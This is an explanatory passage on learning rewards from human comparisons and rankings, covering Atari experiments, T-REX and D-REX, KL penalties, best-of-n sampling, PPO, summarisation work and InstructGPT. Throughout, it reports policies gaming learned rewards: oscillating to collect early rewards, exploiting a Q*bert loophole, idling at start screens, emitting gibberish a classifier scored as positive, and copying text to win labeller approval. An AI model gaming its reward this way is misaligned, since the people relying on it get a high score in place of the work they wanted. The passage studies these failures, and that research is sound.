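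In the other games, the policy usually scored far below the tester. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air, the policy scored about 500, while the tester averaged 74,374. The policy never learned to surface because the reward for shooting enemies until the air ran out outweighed the small penalty for ending the game. Comparisons make errors like this more likely, because a judge comparing rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one comparing 10 and 100. The reward model can only learn how much bigger 100 is if it is also trained on pairs that include rewards in between.

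Human judges did better than synthetic ones only in Beam Rider. They made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their preferences caused more trouble than these mistakes. In Pong and Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't do, and the policy became passive. Rewarding promising behaviour had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but it could also mislead the policy.

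Ibarz and colleagues also tested training without further feedback. They froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. No game improved significantly, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got much worse. The predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the policies had found behaviour that the reward models overvalued.

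One cause was poor timing. Over stretches of 1,000 steps the reward models matched the true score well, but over 25 steps they matched it less well. If a model gives its reward slightly too early, when the player approaches a key instead of when the player picks it up, a policy could collect the reward repeatedly by stepping forwards and backwards. If judges are still at work, they soon see clips of this behaviour and mark it as worse, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. Lasting exploitation occurred only with frozen reward models, although noisy labels led to temporary drops in score even when the judging continued.

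### Training on a fixed ranking

Brown and colleagues proposed T-REX as a way to outperform the demonstrator. It trains a reward network on a fixed set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. By design, the network is then frozen before reinforcement learning starts, and nobody judges the new policy's behaviour. The network's only input is what appears on the screen, so it doesn't require a record of the demonstrator's actions.

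Each Atari game had 12 demonstrations, which make 66 pairs. That is very little data for a neural network that has to learn from images, so T-REX uses shorter clips to make more pairs. It picks two demonstrations, cuts a clip of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. This produces 6,000 pairs, though some labels are wrong because a bad game can contain a good moment. The clip from the better demonstration must start at the same point in the game as the other clip, or later. Otherwise, the network might learn from pairs in which the worse player was already further along. For Enduro, short clips produced a policy that scored nothing, so T-REX used 2,000 pairs of full games with some observations left out.

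T-REX then trained the policy on the learned reward with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The demonstrations also came from PPO policies, saved early in their training on the real score. In the main experiments, the rankings came from the true game scores, so the results show how well T-REX works when a machine's attempts are ranked perfectly.

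The researchers repeated the experiment with rankings by crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw two demonstrations side by side and chose the better one or "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common one became the label. The researchers left out ties and pairs labelled "Not Sure". The table shows both sets of results, each averaged over 30 games from the best of three training runs.

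| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
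| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and scored more than twice as high in four of them. A version of behavioural cloning that works from video did worse than the average demonstration in every game. With the crowdworkers' rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. These rankings were 63–88% accurate in every game except Enduro, where they were less accurate and the policy learned nothing.

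T-REX did slightly better in Beam Rider with 63% accurate labels than with perfect ones, but it failed in Pong with nearly 80%, so accuracy alone doesn't explain these results. It probably matters which pairs the workers got wrong. Confusing two demonstrations of similar quality does little harm, but consistently misjudging what counts as good play teaches the wrong reward. In a separate test on the Hopper robot, the researchers randomly swapped neighbours in the ranking, and T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

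T-REX also learned from recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best novice in three of five games, including Q\*bert, where it scored 6,869 points to the novice's 875. It lost in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600.

The simulated robots were scored by distance travelled. For Hopper, T-REX learned from the nine worst demonstrations, the best of which covered 3.7 units, and produced a policy that covered 15.1. PPO with the true reward covered 15.9. For a robot called HalfCheetah, T-REX raised the distance from 12.5 to 46.9, compared with 199 for the true reward. T-REX failed on a four-legged robot called Ant. When the best demonstration covered 54.6 units, the new policy covered 7.3. The robot policies also received a standard penalty for using too much force, so part of their reward was written by hand.

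Ranking the demonstrations may not require anyone to judge them. In another test on the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by when the learning policy had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. With this ranking, HalfCheetah covered 51.4 units, slightly more than with the true ranking. A recording of a beginner's practice sessions might therefore be enough to teach a machine to do better than the beginner.

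### Making a ranking by adding noise

A demonstrator's attempts may all be about equally good, or nobody may be available to rank them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed generating the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy by behavioural cloning. It then runs the policy at different noise levels, where the noise level is the share of actions replaced with random ones (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in the Atari experiments). D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and uses T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking.

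The noise separates what the demonstrator was trying to do from accidents. For example, if random steering makes the clumsy driver's kart hit the barrier even more often, barrier hits become more common further down the ranking. D-REX then learns to penalise them, whereas maximum-entropy IRL would treat them as something the driver wanted. Features that disappear as noise increases are probably good, and features equally common at every noise level probably don't matter.

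This only works if noise makes performance steadily worse. Brown and colleagues checked this on two simulated robots and seven Atari games and found that it was nearly always true there. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that it may not hold in more complex domains. The assumption would also fail if noise interrupted a bad habit. If the driver brakes too often, for instance, random actions could make the kart faster, and D-REX would learn that speed is bad.

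D-REX started from demonstrations by partly trained policies and beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 94.7 against 59 in Breakout, 248 against 134 in Enduro, and 801 against 720 in Seaquest. It failed in Pong, where it averaged −9.5 while the demonstrations averaged 3.7. Some of the successes were unreliable. On Hopper, D-REX averaged 2,072 against a best demonstration of 1,168, but with a standard deviation of 1,574.

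The learned reward was also often slightly positive for merely staying alive, and some policies accumulated reward by staying at the start screen. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the games into the reward.

The same problem raises a doubt about the successes. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues squeezed the learned reward into the range between 0 and 1 before passing it to PPO, so every additional time step added some reward. In most of these games, a player who survives longer scores more, so D-REX might have learned little more than to stay alive. To test this, they trained policies on a reward of +1 for every time step.

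Policies trained on this crude +1 reward outscored the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert). In Q\*bert the score was 17,074, compared with 850 for the best demonstration and 22,544 for D-REX. But they scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX did better than the +1 reward in every game except Pong, so it learned more than survival. But in some games, a policy can outscore its demonstrator without any information about what the demonstrator wanted.

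### How a learner could surpass its demonstrator

T-REX and D-REX are meant to surpass their demonstrators because of what a ranking reveals, and the argument for this has four premises. For the mediocre kart driver, they are:

1. The driver's intention is better than its execution. Someone who falls off twice a lap still wants to stay on the track.
2. The ranking shows the direction of improvement, which here is towards fewer falls.
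3. That direction still leads to improvement beyond the best lap in the ranking.
4. While the policy improves, it stays in situations where the learned reward is valid.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning can use the reward to outperform the best demonstration. Hero, Pong and Q\*bert are useful tests because they are the three Atari games where Brown and colleagues found that T-REX's learned reward matched the true score poorly on new trajectories.

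Judging a task is often easier than doing it. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment with a system called Deep TAMER, in which people rated an agent's actions as it played and the agent ended up playing better than they could. In T-REX's main experiments, the rankings were always correct because they came from the true score. The crowdworkers provide a more realistic test of human judgement, and they ranked 76–80% of pairs correctly in the three games. The reward went wrong in these games even with perfect rankings, so poor judgement can't explain the failure.

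Rankings contain information that a single expert demonstration lacks. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between three actions, one excellent, one acceptable and one terrible. An expert always picks the excellent one, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may give the other two the same reward. A ranking of all three shows which of those two is better, which matters if the excellent action is unavailable. The researchers also calculated that, for a reward made up of weighted features, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidate rewards, so seven comparisons would rule out about 99% of them.

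Real comparisons are not random, and this caused a problem in Pong. The best of the 12 demonstrations scored −6, so the policy lost in all of them. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a narrow loss takes longer than a 21–0 loss. Among these demonstrations, longer games were probably better games. T-REX learned to prefer long games without a clear win or loss, which fits the ranking even though the aim of the game is to win. No comparison could correct this, because the demonstrations included no quick win to rank above a long loss.

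T-REX counts as a success in Pong because its average score of −2 is better than −6, but it got that score by prolonging the game, and it still lost on average. When twelve demonstrations all fail in the same way, their ranking can be perfectly consistent and still only favour improvements that stop short of success.

**Beyond the best example.** The theory behind D-REX includes a condition under which the learner is guaranteed to surpass the demonstrator:

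best possible return − demonstrator's average return > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and d measures how far the trained policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy. γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 100. If e is at most 0.01 and d is negligible, the guarantee holds as long as the demonstrator's return is more than 2 points below the best possible. If e is 0.5, the guarantee is worthless because the gap would have to be more than 100.

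A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass than a good one. This matters for T-REX's results because its demonstrations were on average 38 times worse than those Ibarz and colleagues used. The condition also depends on the *largest* error in any state, including states far from every demonstration, where a ranking gives no direct evidence.

In Hero, the player explores a mine, blows up walls, avoids enemies and rescues trapped people. T-REX scored 0, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. PPO produced that demonstration after training on the real score, so it could learn the game, and the fault must lie mainly with the learned reward. Brown and colleagues blame poor extrapolation and the game's complexity. They note that Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, where T-REX also failed, likewise combine a maze with several competing aims. Breaking more bricks in Breakout is an improvement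 at almost every stage, but the right direction in a maze changes from room to room, so a pattern that separates bad play from mediocre play may be useless further on.

**Staying where the reward is valid.** In Q\*bert the learned reward also extrapolated poorly, yet T-REX scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The policy had discovered that it could score points repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the pyramid, which never happened in the demonstrations. As in Hero, the policy had moved well outside the behaviour that the ranking covered, but this time the real score happened to rise. D-REX also got its high score in Q\*bert from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

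Whether this counts as surpassing the demonstrator depends on whether the intention was to score points or to change the pyramid's colour. Either way, the score is weak evidence that the reward model captured the intention, because the +1 reward for survival achieved most of the same result. Without Pong and Q\*bert, the argument rests on the five games in which T-REX's policy beat its demonstrations and the learned reward also tracked the true score on better play: Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

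*Imitating the Imperfect* generalises the Q\*bert objection. T-REX and D-REX both optimise a fixed reward, so the policy can reach states that no demonstration contains. Christiano and colleagues' method addresses this by collecting new judgements of the policy's behaviour as it trains, but it needs thousands of them, while T-REX needs at most 66. In Hero, Ibarz and colleagues' system scored about 35,000 and T-REX scored 0, but the comparison isn't fair because the Ibarz policy started from expert play with an average score of 71,023. Their experiment with frozen rewards is a better test because it used reward models that had already worked. In Hero, the score still collapsed once the judging stopped.

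## Applying reward models to text

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers, several of whom had worked on the Atari and robot experiments, began using reward models to train language models. Each trajectory was now a prompt and its response. No program could reliably measure how good a summary was, so the researchers had no equivalent of the hidden game score to check results against, and people had to judge both the training examples and the finished system.

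The policy also started from a pretrained language model instead of random actions. The model already wrote fluent English, so even its first attempts were worth comparing, unlike random play in Montezuma's Revenge. Judges mostly compared the model's own responses, rather than comparing demonstrations as T-REX did, so they could penalize the mistakes the model tended to make.

### A language model that outputs a score

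The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that outputs a single number. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) did this with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Its internal state at each token is a list of 1,280 numbers, and the new layer multiplies each of them by a weight and adds up the results. These weights started at random, but the rest of the network came from the pretrained model. It could already process English, so training on comparisons only had to teach it what people prefer.

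The score usually comes from the model's internal state at the last token, as Lambert explains. These models process text from left to right, so only the last position reflects the whole response. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. It usually takes a single pass through the data, because with more passes the model risks fitting the quirks of individual comparisons.

In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues' network scored every moment of a clip, whereas a text reward model normally scores only the finished response. A 40-token summary gets a single score after the last token, and that score doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Lambert describes variants that output a score after every token or every step of an argument, mainly for reasoning problems.

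### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens when a policy only maximises a score for text. They trained a classifier to recognise positive product reviews and used its output as the reward for continuing passages from novels. The policy soon continued different passages with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this string 99.97% likely to be positive, but its scores for gibberish were meaningless because it had learned from real reviews.

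The solution was to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy*, and subtract a penalty when the trained policy moves away from it. For a prompt x and a response y:

penalised reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the reference policy gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.2 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.35. If the policy gives a response a lower probability than the reference policy does, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

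The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the reference policy. It is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training therefore tries to maximise:

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The penalty is large for gibberish. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each unlikely token adds to the deduction. Suppose the policy is almost certain to write a particular string of 24 tokens, but the reference policy gives each token a probability of one in a thousand. The logarithm of the ratio is then about 24 × 6.9 = 166. Even with β at 0.1, the deduction is 16.6, about twice the reward of 8 that the gibberish earned from the classifier.

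The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the reward alone makes a language model collapse, because the best strategy is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring text. Ziegler and colleagues tried rewarding variety directly, without a reference policy, but the model still produced gibberish, though it was more varied.

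### The best policy under the penalty

For any reward and any β above 0, there is an exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible response to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

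Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing these by their total, 2.154, gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If β is 0.5, the factors are 1, 7.39 and 54.60, and the probabilities become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. The table compares these policies with the reference policy and with a policy that always gives C.

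| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 0.85 |

Always giving C earns the highest reward, but at β = 1 the penalty makes this worse than not training at all.

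You can check the solution by calculating the penalised reward of each response. At β = 1, the policy makes A less likely than before, so A gets a bonus of 0.77 on top of its reward of 0. B loses 0.23 from its reward of 1, and C loses 1.23 from its reward of 2, so all three have a penalised reward of 0.77. If one response had a higher penalised reward than another, the policy could improve by moving some probability to it, so the penalised rewards must be equal at the optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that doesn't train a separate reward model, starts from the same solution.

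The arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores cancels out here too, but the scale of the scores matters, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. In the example, rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with β at 1 give probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of a particular reward model's scores.

If the reference policy gives a response no probability, the formula also gives it none, however high its reward. A very rare response needs a very large reward to become common. Korbak and Perez therefore describe this kind of training as Bayesian inference, in which the reference policy is the prior belief about what to write, the factor exp(r / β) is the evidence, and the solution is the updated belief. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that maximising the penalised objective is equivalent to minimising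 the KL divergence between the policy and this solution.

Developers can't calculate π\* exactly for real text because Z has too many terms to sum, as it does in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. They have to approximate π\*, either by drawing samples from the reference policy or by training a new policy.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate n responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-n sampling*. It uses only the order of the scores and doesn't change the language model, but each answer takes n times as much computation to generate.

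In the three-response example, best-of-4 gives A only if all four samples are A, with probability 0.6^4 = 0.13. It gives C if at least one sample is C, with probability 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34, and B with the remaining probability of 0.53. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL divergence is 0.52. The best KL-penalised policy with the same average reward has a divergence of 0.47, so best-of-4 comes close to the optimum without training.

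*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes both methods as the reference policy multiplied by a function of how highly a response ranks among the reference policy's responses. The function is a power for best-of-n and an exponential for the optimal policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that picks one of the n samples at random, favouring those with higher scores. As n grows, its divergence from the KL-penalised solution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that, under some conditions, this soft version does better than ordinary best-of-n when the reward model's highest scores are misleading.

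Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512, so each further increase in divergence requires many more samples. But *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the formula can give a value that is far too high. For best-of-4 in the example, it gives 0.64 instead of 0.52, because some of the four samples are likely to be identical. If a model always gave the same response, best-of-n would change nothing and the true divergence would be 0, but the formula's value would still grow without limit as n increased.

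### Proximal policy optimization

Reinforcement learning moves the cost from use to training. The trained policy writes one response, which should already be a good one. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to text, each round has four steps:

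1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the system subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A second network, the *value function*, estimates how much better or worse each token made the result.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse, usually in several passes over the same batch.

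Because the reward arrives only at the end, the value function predicts it from the unfinished response. If the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.9 after a certain token, that token gets much of the credit. An action's *advantage* is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. A reward of 1 gives a positive advantage if the value function predicted 0.2, but a negative one if it predicted 1.5.

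Training on the same batch several times saves effort, but it can also change the policy too much based on a few responses. PPO therefore limits how much the policy can gain from any one change. With the usual limit of 20%, if a token starts with a probability of 0.10, the policy gains nothing more by raising it above 0.12 when the advantage is positive, or by lowering it below 0.08 when the advantage is negative. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it, mainly because one robot did far worse than random. The method has changed little since then, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO with the same clipped objective and learned value function.

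This limit doesn't replace the KL penalty, because it applies to one round at a time. If a token's probability starts at 0.10 and rises by 20% in each of ten rounds, it reaches 0.62. The KL penalty compares the policy with the original reference policy in every round.

### Style and summaries with GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a novel in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and two involved summarising news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers from the company Scale AI saw four responses at a time and picked the best, so they didn't have to read a new prompt for every pair. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but even good labellers used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy improved.

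Training a model to write in a particular style required little data. Labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 of these four-way choices to the original model's for 88% of passages in the positive style and 86% in the descriptive style. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference. For 77% of passages, labellers also preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier with a KL penalty.

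Summaries were harder. The researchers used 60,000 of the labellers' choices and kept collecting new ones during training, because a reward model trained only on the original model's summaries gave worse results. For 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, the labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by people.

The model was mostly copying, which explained these suspiciously good numbers. It copied whole sentences from the text 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying the first three sentences beat the trained model on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

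Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found that 26 and 29 were accurate. A model with only supervised fine-tuning got 8 and 19 right, because it often paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The instructions told labellers to penalise false statements but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the labellers rewarded, and the mistake was in the labellers' judgements. Labellers agreed with each other on the best of four Reddit summaries 46% of the time, compared with 61% for the researchers and 25% for random choices.

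In one of the style experiments, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text that labellers would rate lowest. This would normally have led to incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing natural language. Because labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and only noticed after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop training.

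### Better summaries of Reddit posts

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) again used Reddit posts, but with larger models and more careful labelling. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and their dataset contained 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by its author. They fine-tuned a model on these summaries and used it as both the starting point for the policy and the reference policy.

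The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least accurate labellers. Before comparing two summaries, labellers who had not yet seen the post wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

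Collecting judgements continuously had made the 2019 experiments hard to supervise. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected them in large batches and retrained the reward model each time on all the comparisons so far, eventually 64,832. The pairs included summaries from earlier and current policies, from best-of-n sampling and from the original Reddit users. In more than 8,600 pairs, both summaries came from the same PPO policy, so the final reward model had been trained on the kind of text that reinforcement learning produced.

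Labellers preferred the smaller trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Labellers preferred the larger trained model's summaries even more often, partly because they were longer. After adjusting for length, the researchers estimated that labellers would still prefer them about 65% of the time. The larger trained model also copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model of the same size.

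This is better evidence than the game experiments that a learner can surpass its demonstrators, because the judgements came from people and not from a hidden score. But the demonstrators were Reddit users summarising their own posts, not professional writers. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers didn't have the resources to put the same effort into collecting better summaries for supervised training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparisons are more useful than demonstrations for the same effort. Reinforcement learning for the larger model also took a lot of computation, equivalent to one graphics processor running for about 320 days. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the work with openly available models of several sizes.

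The reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

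### Optimising too far

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could trust a reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, lowering β to let each policy move further from the reference policy, and asked labellers to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. The summaries improved at first, as the reward model predicted, but then got worse while the model's scores kept rising.

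This is *overoptimisation*, which means training against a learned reward after the results have stopped getting closer to what people want. The same thing had happened to the Atari policies in Hero after people stopped making judgements. The KL penalty doesn't prevent it if β is too low. With β at 0.05, the final policies had KL divergences of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger one, while one of the overoptimised policies had reached 250.

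Overoptimisation also affects rewards that aren't learned from human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n, with up to 2,048 samples, to maximise ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward models.

Best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same, but PPO had moved further from the reference policy. The exact solution has the smallest possible divergence for its average reward, so PPO had probably not reached it. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar gap on their review task, where they could estimate the exact solution by sampling, and longer training closed most of it. KL divergence is therefore an unreliable guide to how much optimisation is too much. By the usual formula, best-of-n would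 need about 180 million samples per prompt to reach a divergence of 18, as the smaller PPO policy did.

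## InstructGPT and ChatGPT

A chatbot has to handle whatever people type, not only requests for summaries. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was often bad at this because it had only learned to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead wrote three more story assignments in French, as a page of writing exercises might continue.

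The researchers turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using the method that had worked for Reddit summaries: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then a reward model, then PPO. Training the reward model was harder this time because a single network had to score stories, translations, business ideas and answers to factual questions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on a test page called the Playground. About 46% of the prompts in the reward-model dataset asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. More than 96% of the data was in English.

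OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses. Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and answered delicate prompts. OpenAI mostly kept those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time and averaged 6 out of 7 for their writing. Of the 19 who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues say InstructGPT reflects the preferences of this group, working under OpenAI's instructions, rather than human values in general.

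### The three stages of training

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

**Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers had to write most of the first prompts themselves, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. There were fewer distinct tasks than the table suggests, because the researchers paired the same instruction with different sets of worked examples to make several training examples.

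The researchers trained the SFT models on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop. But labellers kept preferring the later versions, which also scored higher on the reward model. How well a model predicted a demonstrator's exact words was evidently a poor guide to how much people would like its answers, so the researchers used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT model.

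To train the reward model, the researchers had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Most of the responses came from SFT models and some from PPO policies. Labellers could mark ties, but the researchers left these out of training. To save money, they usually had only one labeller rank each set.

At first, the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and trained on them with the usual pairwise loss, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass. When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the network trained on the same text eight times and began to memorise it. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single update. The network then had to score each of the nine responses only once for all 36 pairs, which also saved a lot of computation. They averaged the loss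 over the pairs so that a prompt with 36 pairs counted no more than a prompt with 6.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored the answers of a policy with 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes predict preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it less suitable for PPO, whose value function started as a copy of the reward model. The larger model would also have required much more computation during PPO, and in early tests the smaller one produced equally good policies.

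To test the reward model, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The resulting models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of labellers in the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

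A better reward model may still have been possible. If labellers judge independently and every pair is equally difficult, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each labeller picks the more popular response about 84% of the time, because 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. A reward model that always identified the more popular response would then match a labeller's choice about 84% of the time. But if labellers all agree on some pairs and guess on the rest, no model can match their choices more than 72.6% of the time. The real limit is probably between these two figures.

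**Reinforcement learning.** PPO needed only prompts, because the reward model scored the responses. Each policy generated 256,000 responses, or about eight per prompt. The researchers set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to 0.02. Labellers rated policies highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and gave low ratings to policies with no penalty or a β of 2.

This training made the policy worse at some other tasks, such as translation and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text:

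objective = expected penalised reward + γ × expected log π(pretraining text)

The penalised reward is the same as in the Reddit experiments. The new term's weight, γ, was 27.8. For every response the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pretraining examples, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this extra term.

A stronger KL penalty couldn't replace mixing in pretraining data. When the researchers raised β to 100 times its normal value on the smallest model, the lost skills did not fully return and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the policy with the original model only on customers' prompts, and a policy can stay close to the original on those prompts while losing the ability to translate French.

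Training InstructGPT took much less computation than pretraining GPT-3. The largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days to train, and PPO with the pretraining term took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Labellers compared answers from InstructGPT and GPT-3 to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

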